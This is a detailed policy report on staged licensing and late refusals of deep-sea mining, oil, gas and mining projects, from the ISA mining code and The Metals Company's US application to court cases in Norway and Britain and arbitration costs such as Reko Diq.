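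The missing rules are also affecting exploration. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that the Commission's chair told the Council in July 2026 that many contractors were spending far less than they had projected, and that they blamed the lack of rules for mining. Contractors have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because a company has little reason to pay for a detailed survey if it doesn't know what it will need the survey to show.

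Some of what it may have to prove is already in the draft. Negotiators have proposed two trials:

- Test mining would take place during exploration, with equipment on a reduced scale. A company would normally have to complete it before applying for a mining contract, and would use the results in its environmental impact assessment.
- Pilot mining would take place after the company had won the contract but before commercial production. It would check the full production system and improve understanding of cumulative damage.

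Delegates disagree about who should decide whether a company has passed the pilot. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that a few delegations considered this a scientific matter for the Commission that needed no Council decision, while a regional group opposed them. One delegate thought two separate trials would be too expensive. Another wanted the Authority to be able to suspend or end a project if the pilot broke environmental limits. Without a power like this, the pilot would produce useful measurements but couldn't stop a project from going ahead.

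### Contracts before plans

Critics say that the Authority granted rights before it worked out the limits. It signed its first exploration contracts in 2001 and adopted its first regional environmental plan, for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in 2012. In July 2026 the Council was still urging the Commission to finish plans for the north-west Pacific and the Indian Ocean, where contractors already hold exploration rights. Norway, by contrast, is supposed to assess a whole area of sea before any company has a claim there.

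Rights granted before a regional plan exists limit what the plan can do. During the July talks, one delegate argued that a contract should stay valid if a regional plan later came to cover its area. Observers replied that without a plan "there must be no application in the first place". Both positions make sense. A contractor that has paid for years of surveys shouldn't lose its contract because officials were slow, but a plan that has to work around every existing contract can protect only the areas contractors didn't choose.

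The Authority's best defence is that a sensible plan for the deep sea requires data, which explorers collect. This is partly true. The Commission's chair said that some contractors had done excellent science, but that many needed to explain better how their studies would support impact assessments and baseline data. Baseline data are measurements of undisturbed conditions, used to judge later damage. If exploration is supposed to supply the evidence for the next decision, somebody should specify that evidence before exploration begins.

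Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They can still ask for one because no mining has started, which is an argument for licensing in separate stages. But 31 exploration contracts already exist, and each contractor has spent money expecting a next stage.

### The two-year rule

The states that negotiated the seabed regime foresaw that opponents might block mining by never finishing the rules, so a 1994 agreement on implementing the convention includes what delegates call the two-year rule. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the convention and any provisional rules it has adopted.

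Nauru invoked the rule in June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a contractor owned by The Metals Company, a Vancouver firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. The Council declared that nobody should mine commercially without rules, but didn't settle how it would handle an application. Lawyers disagree about whether a duty to "consider and provisionally approve" allows the Council to refuse.

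When a regulator is slow, the applicant normally bears the burden. The two-year rule shifts much of that burden to the regulator, which may have to judge an application without agreed standards. This is a reasonable protection against deliberate delay. But one state, acting for one company, can start the two-year period for everybody, and the rule applies equally whether delegates are stalling or don't yet know how much damage mining would do.

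The pressure may have helped bring all the draft mining rules into a single text, which the Council was working from by March 2024. The Council has since revised that text several times but has not adopted it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026) reports that the Council invited further written proposals by 1 October 2026 and will next meet in March and July 2027. The code remains unfinished in December 2026, more than three years after Nauru's deadline.

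### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In March 2025, just before a Council meeting ended, delegates learned that The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, intended to seek permission to mine under the 1980 Act instead. Congress had meant the Act as a stopgap until an international treaty took over, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The United States never joined the treaty, so the Act stayed in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, and TMC USA applied within days.

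The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States maintains that it can license its own companies under its own statute. In July 2026, member states considered asking an international tribunal about the legal consequences, but couldn't agree on whether to ask or what to ask.

The company kept its old rights when it sought new ones. Greenpeace told the Council that NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), had collected data under their contracts with the Authority, and that the data had directly informed TMC USA's applications. If so, the company explored with the Authority's permission and is using the results to seek a mining permit from a different regulator. The Authority assumed that whoever explored under its contracts would have to return to it for permission to mine. A government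 that approves an AI training run might similarly assume that the developer will return for permission to deploy.

The Authority has struggled to respond. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors, asking about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. NORI and TOML called the inquiry unlawful and took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases to come before the Chamber. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain to both companies the procedures behind the inquiry, but did not decide who was right.

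Later that month the Council extended NORI's exploration contract, as the Commission had recommended. Several states insisted that the extension did not settle whether NORI had complied with its obligations. That is a fair legal distinction, and it let the Council avoid punishing a company before completing the inquiry. The extension also left The Metals Company with a renewed claim under the international system while the company pursued a permit outside that system.

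### One application for two stages

In the United States, an explorer used to have to obtain a licence before applying for a recovery permit. In January 2026, while TMC was applying, NOAA revised its regulations to let a company seek both together, as *TMC says consolidated permit application passes US compliance* reports. TMC USA became the first applicant to do so. Its application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which the company estimates to hold 619 million tonnes of wet nodules.

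Combining the steps saves time, but NOAA loses the chance to watch a company explore under an American licence before considering whether it should mine. The Metals Company can point to more than a decade of environmental studies and engineering work. However, NOAA did not supervise the exploration that produced this record, and the company's opponents dispute its quality. Lowrey says the application describes a 2022 mining test without mentioning a wastewater spill that occurred during it.

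NOAA must still make several decisions in sequence. According to WorkBoat, a maritime trade publication, NOAA found in April 2026 that the application contained the required information. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) reports that the agency opened 60 days of public comment in August and announced a hearing for 13 October. NOAA will next assess the company's finances, technology and plans to decide whether to certify the application. If it certifies the application, it will prepare an environmental impact statement, take more comments and make a final decision.

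A separate, exploration-only application from TMC USA, covering another part of the zone, is further along. NOAA certified it in May and began preparing an impact statement in August. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had certified the application without letting the public see the relevant documents.

On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had announced no decision by early December. The company referred to a decision on the licence and the permit, but under the sequence WorkBoat describes, the December decision would more likely be certification, and the impact statement would follow.

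## Where have oil and mining projects been refused?

Governments have refused oil and mining projects at every stage of permitting, but they find it easiest before a company has discovered anything. After a discovery, setbacks usually occur because the government demands a better application or a court sends an approval back to the ministry that gave it. Most of the large projects that have lost their approvals in court since 2020 are now in production or under construction. A few late refusals remain in force, notably that of Pebble, a proposed copper and gold mine in Alaska.

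### Areas closed to new licences

A government can block projects without refusing any applications by not offering areas for licensing. France (2017), Denmark (2020) and Ireland (2021) stopped granting new licences for oil and gas exploration, mainly because of climate change. Greenland's government announced the same policy in 2021. Denmark also cancelled a licensing round and set 2050 as the last year of production.

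Bans of this kind usually spare companies that already hold licences. In November 2025 the British government confirmed that it would issue no more licences to explore for new fields. Less than a year later it approved production at Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field. The ban did not affect Jackdaw because its owners had held their rights for many years and were already seeking approval for a later stage.

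A later parliament can also lift a ban. New Zealand stopped issuing offshore exploration permits in 2018 and changed the law in 2025 to allow them again. El Salvador banned all metal mining in 2017 and repealed the ban in December 2024. The ban on mining in Antarctica, agreed in 1991, has lasted longer, probably because many states would have to agree to end it and because nobody has yet found anything there worth mining.

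Norway has kept some waters closed to oil drilling without a permanent ban. Parliament opened part of the sea off Lofoten in 1994, but the government halted activity there in 2001 after very little drilling, and parliament never opened the neighbouring waters off Vesterålen and Senja. Fishing and tourism are important on that coast. Small parties made the closure a condition of supporting successive governments, so it has depended on a bargain that politicians renew every few years.

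The same kind of bargain halted Norwegian seabed mining. In January 2024 Norway's parliament opened a large area of the Norwegian and Greenland seas to mineral exploration. That December the Socialist Left Party made cancelling the first licensing round a condition of supporting the budget, and a year later another budget deal postponed licences until at least 2029. Parliament had followed the full opening procedure, but no company held any rights yet, so it was simple to reverse course.

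### The Great Australian Bight

BP won exploration permits in the Great Australian Bight, off Australia's south coast, in 2011. It also needed NOPSEMA, the national offshore regulator, to accept an environment plan before it could drill. The plan had to describe the risks of the wells and how BP would handle them. The main worry was a blowout in deep, rough water a long way from help.

In October 2015, BP submitted a plan for four wells. NOPSEMA replied the next month that the plan didn't yet meet the requirements, and gave BP a chance to change it. BP resubmitted in March 2016 and got the same answer in May. It then split the programme and submitted a plan for two of the wells, and in September NOPSEMA asked for more information. BP dropped the project on 11 October 2016.

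NOPSEMA never made a final decision, though people often describe this as a refusal. BP said that the wells couldn't compete with its other investments, and denied that the regulator's process was the cause. That explanation is believable, because oil prices had roughly halved since 2014, but a company that expected to lose would say the same thing. A year of unsuccessful drafts must have made the project less attractive, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected BP's decision.

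Equinor's later attempt supports BP's explanation. Equinor, BP's former partner in the permits, took over the project and had to revise its own plan several times before NOPSEMA accepted it in December 2019. Two months later Equinor also dropped out, saying the well wasn't commercially competitive, and nobody drilled it.

A refusal can also fail in court. In 2022 Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, refused to extend a permit for gas exploration off Sydney, after secretly having himself sworn in as a second resources minister. The Federal Court quashed his refusal in 2023, after the government accepted that he had appeared to prejudge the matter. Ministers reconsidered the application and refused it again in January 2025.

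### Refusals after a discovery

Two of the clearest refusals at the development stage were in New Zealand. Each company already held a mining permit, which gave it the right to the minerals, but it also needed a marine consent from a separate body, the Environmental Protection Authority. The authority's decision-makers had to favour caution if their information was uncertain or inadequate.

Trans-Tasman Resources wanted to dig up to 50 million tonnes of iron-bearing sand a year from the seabed off Taranaki, remove the ore and put the rest back. It received its mining permit in May 2014, but in June a committee of New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority refused consent. The committee thought the application premature because the company hadn't done enough to establish how the mining would affect the seabed, marine life and the people who already used the area.

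After the refusal, the company applied again in 2016 with more evidence. A new committee split two to two in 2017, and the chair used a casting vote to approve the mine. The High Court quashed that consent in 2018, and the company lost its final appeal in 2021, when the Supreme Court sent the application back to the Authority. The company withdrew from the rehearing in 2024 and applied in 2025 under a new fast-track law, still for much the same mine.

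Chatham Rock Phosphate had held a mining permit since 2013 and planned to collect phosphate nodules from the Chatham Rise, a raised area of seabed east of New Zealand. In February 2015 the Authority refused consent because the mining would permanently damage seabed life, including protected corals, and would bring the country only modest economic benefits. The company kept its permit and talked of applying again.

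The two committees refused for different reasons. The Chatham committee concluded that the damage would be too great. The first Trans-Tasman committee thought it had too little information, which left the company free to do more research and apply again. Both committees turned down a company that another part of the state had just encouraged, and it surely helped that neither was responsible for promoting mining.

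Other refusals at this stage had a wider range of reasons:

| Project | Refusal | Main reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombrina Mare oil field, Italy | The economic development ministry refused a production concession in 2016 | Parliament had restored a ban on drilling close to the coast | The owner claimed damages |
| Central Queensland Coal, Australia | The federal environment minister refused the mine in February 2023 | Risk to the Great Barrier Reef and local water | The refusal ended the application |
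| Barryroe oil field, Ireland | The environment minister refused the next-stage right in May 2023 | Doubts that the applicant could pay for the work | The field stayed undeveloped |
| Kvanefjeld rare-earth deposit, Greenland | The government refused an exploitation licence in 2023 | A 2021 law banned mining of deposits containing too much uranium | The owner continued an arbitration it had begun in 2022 |

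At Ombrina Mare and Kvanefjeld, legislators changed the law after the companies had explored. Nothing about the deposits had changed, and the companies understandably felt cheated. But if no later parliament could change the conditions, the only real decision point would be at the start.

In a more ordinary use of refusal, Britain's offshore environmental regulator, OPRED, rejected Shell's plan for the Jackdaw gas field in October 2021 on environmental grounds. Shell changed how it would process the gas, which reduced the expected emissions, and OPRED approved the new plan in June 2022. The refusal delayed the project by eight months and produced a somewhat cleaner design, but it did not stop the field's development.

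### The Pebble veto

The Pebble deposit lies in the headwaters of Bristol Bay, which has one of the world's great salmon runs. Its owners explored it for years on state mining claims. A mine would also need a federal permit to put waste into streams and wetlands. In November 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the US Army Corps of Engineers refused that permit as contrary to the public interest.

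In January 2023, under Joe Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further, using a power in the Clean Water Act to stop anyone using certain waters for disposal, whatever the Corps might decide later. Trustees for Alaska, a law firm representing groups that helped defend the EPA's veto in court, says in *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026) that the decision prohibits or restricts disposal of mining waste in three watersheds and effectively prevents Pebble or any similar large mine there. After an ordinary refusal, a company can submit a better plan, but the EPA's decision covered the location as well as the plan.

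The EPA proposed restrictions on the Pebble mine in 2014 and abandoned them in 2019, so the mine's owners had some reason to expect that Trump's return would save the project. It hasn't so far, and in June 2026 the EPA argued that the previous administration had been right to block the mine (Willson, 2026, *Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court*).

On 1 December 2026, federal judge Sharon Gleason upheld most of the EPA's veto of Pebble Mine. Alaska Beacon's *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (2026) reports that she accepted three of the agency's four findings of unacceptable harm. Among other harms, the mine would permanently destroy 8.5 miles of salmon streams and alter another 29 miles. She ruled against the part of the veto covering alternative mine designs that affect wetlands, and asked for further written arguments about it.

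Pebble is strong evidence that a government can refuse a valuable project late and make the refusal last. The EPA had specific physical findings that a judge could check against the record. It also had allies in the region's tribes, its fishing industry and the Bristol Bay Native Corporation. Many projects lack opponents this well organised and economically important.

### Finch and the British fields

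A small oil site at Horse Hill in Surrey led to the most important recent British decision. In 2019 the county council gave planning permission for more wells and decades of production there. The environmental assessment included about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from building and running the site, but left out the more than 10 million tonnes that burning the oil would release.

Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission, and in June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that somebody would inevitably burn the oil, so the council had to assess the resulting emissions as an effect of extraction before deciding. The judges did not require the council to refuse permission. A council that counts all 10 million tonnes and explains why it still approves the wells may well be acting lawfully.

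The ruling soon affected larger projects. In September 2024 the High Court quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England, and the developer withdrew its application the following year. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session quashed the approvals for Jackdaw and for Rosebank, a large oil field west of Shetland, because officials hadn't assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The government no longer defended the approvals. The judge let the companies keep building while they sought new approvals, but barred them from extracting any oil or gas until those were granted.

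Jackdaw's new approval took 21 months. In July 2026 the government opened another consultation on the field, which belonged to Adura, the company to which Shell and Equinor had moved their British fields (World Oil, *UK opens public consultation on Adura's Jackdaw gas field*, 2026). The government approved the field on 21 October (Reuters, *UK Approves Long-delayed Jackdaw Gas Field on Energy Security Grounds*, 2026). In the announcement, ministers said they expected Jackdaw to raise domestic gas production by around 6% at its peak, and cited turmoil in the Middle East (reproduced in Oil & Gas Online, *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Green Light*, 2026). The field began producing in November.

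The Rosebank oil field is still awaiting a decision. EconoTimes' *Burnham Says Rosebank Decision Will Come Soon Amid Delay Reports* (2026) noted on 3 December that the official register listed it as "Under Review". According to Federalna's *Odluka o razvoju najvećeg nerazvijenog naftnog polja u Britaniji odgođena* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a decision soon, while British media expected it to be delayed into 2027. Ninety-two Labour members of parliament have signed a letter against the field, but others in the party, particularly from Scotland, want the jobs.

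The court required the government to consider a fact it had ignored, but how ministers act on that fact is still a political decision. They approved Jackdaw, which supplies gas to British homes, and are hesitating over Rosebank, whose owners would sell its oil on international markets. Because of the delay, Rosebank's owners have spent nearly two years able to build but not produce.

### Norway's three fields

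Litigation in Norway shows a weakness in staged approval, which is that authorities can defer an assessment to a later stage and then skip it. In 2016 environmental groups challenged new exploration licences in the Barents Sea. The Supreme Court rejected their case in 2020, partly because the authorities could still assess the emissions from burning any oil when a company submitted a development plan. The ministry then approved plans for several North Sea fields without assessing those emissions.

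The fields were Breidablikk, which the ministry approved on 29 June 2021; Tyrving, on 5 June 2023; and Yggdrasil, a group of three fields, on 28 June 2023. The dates come from the Oslo District Court judgment in *Greenpeace Nordic and Nature and Youth Norway v. the Norwegian Government* (2024), which the two groups won at first instance.

In response, the ministry belatedly assessed the combustion emissions and decided in August and December 2024 not to reverse its approvals. The Borgarting Court of Appeal held in November 2025 that those decisions were invalid too, according to the law firm Schjødt's *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment*. The court didn't order the companies to stop. OE Digital's *Norway Court Rules Against Oilfield Developments* reports that the court gave the government six months to try to correct the approvals.

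The Supreme Court of Norway ruled on the case on 13 November 2026 and summarised its judgment in *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026). All eleven judges agreed that the ministry must have an assessment of combustion emissions and their effect on global warming before it approves a development plan. They also agreed that the assessment doesn't have to trace the particular damage that the extra warming would do, and that the ministry doesn't have to compare the emissions with a remaining carbon budget.

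All eleven judges thought the ministry had originally approved the fields without a proper assessment, but they split six to five on whether the assessment must also take account of the combined emissions from other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf. The majority thought it must, and found the approvals invalid because the ministry's later work had looked at each project without that total. The minority thought the later work had repaired the original mistake and would have ruled for the ministry.

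I don't expect the companies to lose any of these fields. They weren't parties to the case, so their permits do not automatically lapse, and the ministry must decide again on a proper basis. Breidablikk and Tyrving are already producing, and Aker BP plans to start Yggdrasil in 2027 (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). The ministry could in principle still refuse them, but that would now mean closing working oil fields.

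The majority's reasoning still matters for future plans because officials now have to consider the total emissions from all fields each time they assess one. One field's emissions always look tiny beside the world's, so a ministry that considers each field alone can approve every one without considering the total.

### Other approvals that failed in court

At Engebø, in western Norway, a company mines rutile, a titanium mineral, and pipes the fine waste into a fjord, where it smothers life on part of the seabed. The company got its discharge permit in 2016 and its operating licence in 2022, and began mining in 2024. On 17 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the permit and the licence were invalid (Supreme Court of Norway, *The permits for mining at Engebøfjellet are invalid*, 2026).

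The problem at Engebø was the authorities' justification for the mine, not a missing study. Water law allows a project to worsen a fjord's condition only for an overriding public interest. The authorities had relied on revenue, jobs and people continuing to live in the area, which the court considered insufficient. The state also argued that the mine would secure supplies of a strategic mineral, but the court found that officials hadn't based their decisions on that. The authorities must now reconsider the case, and strategic supply is the obvious argument for them to try.

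Two other projects lost approvals in court but regained them fairly quickly. In 2021 a federal judge threw out the approval of ConocoPhillips's Willow oil project in northern Alaska, partly because officials had ignored emissions from burning the oil abroad. The government approved a smaller version in 2023, and construction went ahead. In Australia, a court cancelled the acceptance of Santos's drilling plan for the Barossa gas field in 2022 because the company hadn't consulted Tiwi Islanders properly. Santos consulted again, the offshore regulator NOPSEMA accepted a new plan in 2023, and gas began to flow in 2025.

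Courts also reject many challenges. In August 2026, a federal judge upheld the approval of the Stibnite mine in Idaho (Northey 2026, *Green groups lose court bid to halt Idaho mine*). Successful challenges get more attention, so the cases in Norway and Britain could give the false impression that courts routinely overturn approvals.

A court that quashes an approval for a procedural mistake asks the authority to decide again. An authority that wanted the project the first time will probably approve it again, unless the information missing from the first decision is a surprise or the government has changed. Such litigation delays projects and improves the evidence, but it stops a project mainly when the owner runs out of money or patience, or when the authority already had doubts.

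### Refusals on safety grounds

Few of these decisions depended on whether a company could operate safely. NOPSEMA's questions to BP came closest to that issue, since a blowout is both an accident and an environmental disaster. The Pebble, Chatham Rise and Central Queensland Coal decisions concerned damage that would happen even if the projects went as planned. The British and Norwegian oil cases concerned climate assessments, and Barossa concerned consultation.

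One likely reason is that safety problems look fixable. An inspector who finds a faulty valve can withhold consent until the company replaces it, and nobody records a refusal. The company can't replace a salmon stream that its proposed waste dump would bury. If this explanation is right, safety regulators may influence projects a good deal without refusing many.

Authorities have stopped work on safety grounds when they couldn't specify how to make it safe. In August 2019, hydraulic fracturing (pumping fluid underground to crack gas-bearing rock) caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake near Blackpool in north-west England. The Oil and Gas Authority concluded that it couldn't reliably predict the size of such earthquakes, and in November the government stopped giving consent for fracturing in England. A later government lifted this moratorium in September 2022, and its successor restored it the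 next month.

In the Netherlands, the huge Groningen gas field had been producing for decades when earthquakes began damaging thousands of houses. After a magnitude 3.6 earthquake in 2012, the government gradually lowered the production limit. Production ended in 2023 with a great deal of gas still in the ground, and parliament made the closure permanent in 2024. Because officials could revise the production limit every year, they could respond to a danger that hardly anyone had considered when production began in the 1960s.

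The authorities in both England and the Netherlands allowed the activity first and stopped it after earthquakes had shaken people's homes. The earthquakes were evidence that no applicant could explain away. England stopped after only a few wells had been fractured, while the Netherlands took half a century. Neither precedent is especially reassuring for a technology whose first serious accident might be very large.

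### Returned and withdrawn applications

Refusals are hard to count because a regulator can return an application without refusing it. In September 2026 New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority returned a fast-track application from Bathurst Resources to extend coal mining on the Stockton and Denniston plateaux by 25 years. News Wire's *Bathurst Denniston coal mine fast-track bid sent back* (2026) reports that officials found the application incomplete because it needed further work on a wildlife approval and on the consent of a reserve's manager. Bathurst said it would resubmit soon.

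The Otago Daily Times reported the same event under the headline *Fast-track application to mine Denniston Plateau rejected*, although no panel had considered whether the mine was a good idea. The case would therefore appear in a list of refusals compiled from headlines, but not in one compiled from the Authority's decisions on the merits.

A project that has been refused can later be approved, as happened with Hananui, a salmon farm rather than a mine, off the south of New Zealand. Its owners applied for consent in 2019 and later withdrew. They applied again in 2020 under a different procedure, and the authorities declined the project in August 2023. They lodged a third application in November 2025 and won approval in 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Open ocean salmon farm Fast-tracked* (2026).

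Hananui's refusal rate depends on the counting method. One of its three applications was refused, which gives 33%. Leaving out the application that was withdrawn gives one refusal in two decisions, or 50%. Counting projects by their final outcome gives 0%. All three figures are correct, so a study that doesn't state its method can make a regulator look strict or feeble.

### How often do authorities say no?

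The famous refusals don't show how often projects are refused, because they come without a count of everything the same authorities approved. Calculating a refusal rate would require every application at a given permit stage over a fixed period, with its final outcome. Norway and Britain publish enough to make approved fields easy to find, but that is only part of the data needed, and the cases here provide no refusal rate for Norwegian development plans or British field consents.

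New Zealand's fast-track scheme illustrates the difficulty of measuring refusals. Its panels had approved 31 projects of all kinds by 10 August 2026, taking an average of 119 working days for each decision. News Wire's *New Zealand's largest ironsand mine at Taharoa gets fast-track approval* (2026) reports that the total had reached 39 by 4 December, including an expansion of the Taharoa mine. A refusal rate can't be calculated from these totals without the number of projects the panels declined, and even that rate would leave out applicants who withdrew.

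Decisions under Australia's national environmental law give a rough idea of how often projects are refused. Since 2000, developers of all kinds, including mining companies, have referred several thousand projects to the federal environment minister, and ministers have refused a few dozen at most, or around 1% or less. The rate is higher among projects that a minister decided, because many of those referred turned out not to need the minister's approval.

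The procedure for Australian offshore environment plans keeps refusals down. If NOPSEMA isn't satisfied with a first submission, it has to give the company a reasonable chance to improve it. BP went through this more than once. Its plan failed by any sensible standard, but a count of refusals wouldn't include it.

The number of EPA vetoes is also a misleading guide to how often projects are refused. The Pebble veto was only the fourteenth since Congress created the power in 1972, while the Army Corps authorises tens of thousands of activities in American waters every year. But the veto was never meant to be the normal way to stop a project. The Corps itself can refuse a permit or demand changes, as it had already done with Pebble.

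Even a perfect count of refusals would not measure how strict a regulator is. A strict regulator might start with 100 possible projects. After early talks, the companies drop 40. They apply for the other 60 and withdraw 12 when the questions get difficult. The regulator refuses 2 of the remaining 48, a refusal rate of about 4%. A lax regulator that received 48 applications, asked few questions and refused only the 2 worst would have the same rate, although the strict regulator may have stopped dozens of bad projects.

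The strict regulator can't be credited with stopping all 52 projects that were dropped before a decision. The price of oil may have fallen, or the geology may have been disappointing, as seems to have happened fairly often in Norway's drill-or-drop decisions. The regulator may also have deterred some good projects. Company statements aren't reliable evidence of the cause, since companies have reasons to blame regulators when they want easier rules and the market when they don't want to admit their plan was poor.

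Comparing first drafts with approved plans would give better evidence. If applicants regularly moved wells, cut discharges or abandoned the worst sites after officials objected, the regulator could be strict despite a low refusal rate. Jackdaw's redesign in 2022 and Willow's smaller footprint in 2023 are examples of such changes, though the first required a refusal and the second a lawsuit. If officials approved the plans almost unchanged, it would be more likely that they seldom meant to stop anyone.

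## What does a late refusal cost, and does the cost weaken later gates?

A late refusal can cost a government anywhere from nothing to several billion dollars, depending largely on what officials promised the company before it invested. Refusal also becomes harder to justify as a project advances, even if the government owes no compensation. Once a company has paid for most of a project, finishing it costs little and still brings the full benefit, so an honest regulator will accept risks it would have rejected at the start.

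### A promise to a copper explorer

Foreign companies can often take a state to international arbitration, usually under an investment treaty. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Its tribunals normally award money rather than order the state to grant the permit.

One of the largest awards arose from Reko Diq, a copper and gold deposit in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. Tethyan Copper, owned by the mining companies Antofagasta and Barrick Gold, took over a 75% share of an exploration venture there in 2006. It applied for a mining lease in 2011, and the province refused. In July 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest and about $62 million in costs, according to Tethyan's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton (2019). The total is just over $5.9 billion.

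Tethyan had an unusually strong promise. Under the joint venture agreement, an explorer that decided to build a mine could convert its exploration licence into a mining licence, "subject only to compliance with routine Government requirements". ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction and Liability* traces this promise to BHP, the mining company whose place Tethyan later took. In 1993 BHP complained that the province's rules gave an explorer only a "preferential right" to a lease and asked for an absolute one. The province agreed.

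Pakistan argued that officials had kept some discretion. The provincial rules did set conditions for a lease, including that it be in the interest of developing Balochistan's minerals. The tribunal accepted this, but reasoned that the province had already judged the project to be in its interest when it went into business with the explorer. It also considered officials' conduct after 2006, because Tethyan spent most of its exploration money after that. In 2007, for example, the province's representatives agreed to a full feasibility study with a preliminary budget of $106.5 million.

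Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the joint venture agreement had been void from the beginning. The ruling didn't help Pakistan, because everyone had treated the agreement as valid while Tethyan was spending its money. An early approval can therefore be expensive for a government even if its officials had no power to give it.

Officials also handled the refusal badly. IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019) reports that the tribunal found evidence that Pakistan planned its own mine at the site. Officials gave Tethyan inadequate reasons and denied it a meeting. A government that refused a lease after a fair hearing, because of well-documented damage to the water supply, might have done better.

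Before interest, the damages were between 19 and 27 times what Tethyan had invested, because the tribunal based them on the estimated future profits of the mine that Tethyan had hoped to build. IISD puts the original investment at $150 million, while Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019) gives the company's own figure of more than $220 million. The refusal didn't last, because Pakistan reached a settlement in 2022 under which Barrick returned to develop Reko Diq.

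### Weaker promises in El Salvador and Italy

Pac Rim, a gold company, explored a deposit called El Dorado in El Salvador and applied for a mining concession in December 2004. The country's mining law required applicants to show that they owned the land or had its owners' permission, which Pac Rim didn't do. Its exploration licences for El Dorado expired ten days after it applied. Officials still let it keep working there until the president publicly opposed mining in 2008.

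Pac Rim argued that this tolerance showed the government recognised its right to a concession. The tribunal disagreed, according to ICSID's *Pac Rim Cayman LLC v. The Republic of El Salvador* (2016). One of the company's own witnesses had testified that nobody had ever assured the company that an unlawful application would succeed. The tribunal dismissed every claim and ordered the company to pay $8 million towards El Salvador's legal costs, according to IISD's *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*. El Salvador had spent about $11.9 million on lawyers and $0.9 million on its share of the tribunal's costs, so it was still nearly $5 million out of pocket.

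Both companies found valuable minerals and neither got its lease. The promise explains much of the difference in outcome, but Pac Rim's application was also defective, so the two cases don't isolate the effect of the promise.

Italy's refusal of the Ombrina Mare oil field is harder to learn from. In 2014 Rockhopper, a British company, paid about €36 million for the businesses that held the exploration permit and a pending application to produce. The project had all its technical and environmental authorisations when Italy refused the production concession, according to OE Digital's *Oil Firm Rockhopper 'Disappointed, But Not Surprised' as Italy Seeks to Overturn*. In 2022 a tribunal held that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation. It awarded about €190.7 million plus interest, more than five times the purchase price, according to International Arbitration Society's *Rockhopper Exploration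 Plc v. Italian Republic*.

In June 2025 a review committee annulled the entire award because one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose an old criminal conviction in Italy, followed by an acquittal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. This reason was unrelated to whether Italy owed Rockhopper money. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that the company has begun a new case and will receive €31 million from an insurance policy against annulment. The refusal's final cost to Italy is still unknown ten years later.

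### How American law caps the cost

Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of leasing*, the Secretary of the Interior can suspend an offshore oil project after the government has sold the lease, if the work threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to people, property or the environment. The company gets extra time on its lease to make up for the delay, unless its gross negligence or wilful violation caused the suspension.

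The Secretary can cancel a lease only after holding a hearing and concluding that further work would probably cause serious harm, that the threat won't fall to an acceptable level within a reasonable time, and that cancelling is better than continuing. Work must normally have been suspended for five years before the lease is cancelled, though the company can ask for a shorter wait.

For leases issued since September 1978, the company then receives the lower of two amounts. One is the fair value of its rights, after deducting expected costs, including liability for oil spills. The other is what it has spent on the lease and the project, with interest, minus any revenue. Suppose a company has paid $40 million for a lease, spent $60 million on exploration, and earned nothing. Ignoring interest, it would get $100 million if its rights were worth $500 million, but only $30 million if they were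 worth $30 million. Under the same formula, Tethyan would have received a few hundred million dollars at most, even with interest.

Different rules apply when the Secretary rejects a development plan, mostly outside the Gulf of Mexico. The U.S. Code's *Oil and gas development and production* denies compensation to a company that can't show it would comply with the law. If the Secretary rejects the plan because it threatens national security, or because exceptional circumstances make serious harm likely, the company can reapply for five years. After that, the government must cancel the lease and compensate the company. Companies therefore bear the cost of failing requirements they knew about, while the public pays for most unexpected problems. This division seems fair, although five years is a long time to leave a dangerous project undecided.

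### Paying for a change of policy

A government can owe a company money even if it never promised to approve the company's plans. In 1981 two oil companies paid the United States $156 million for leases off North Carolina, which let them explore only if they obtained further permissions. In August 1990 a new law barred the Interior Department from approving any exploration there for at least 13 months while a panel studied the environment. The department told North Carolina's governor that the companies' plan was "approvable in all respects" but that the department could no longer approve it.

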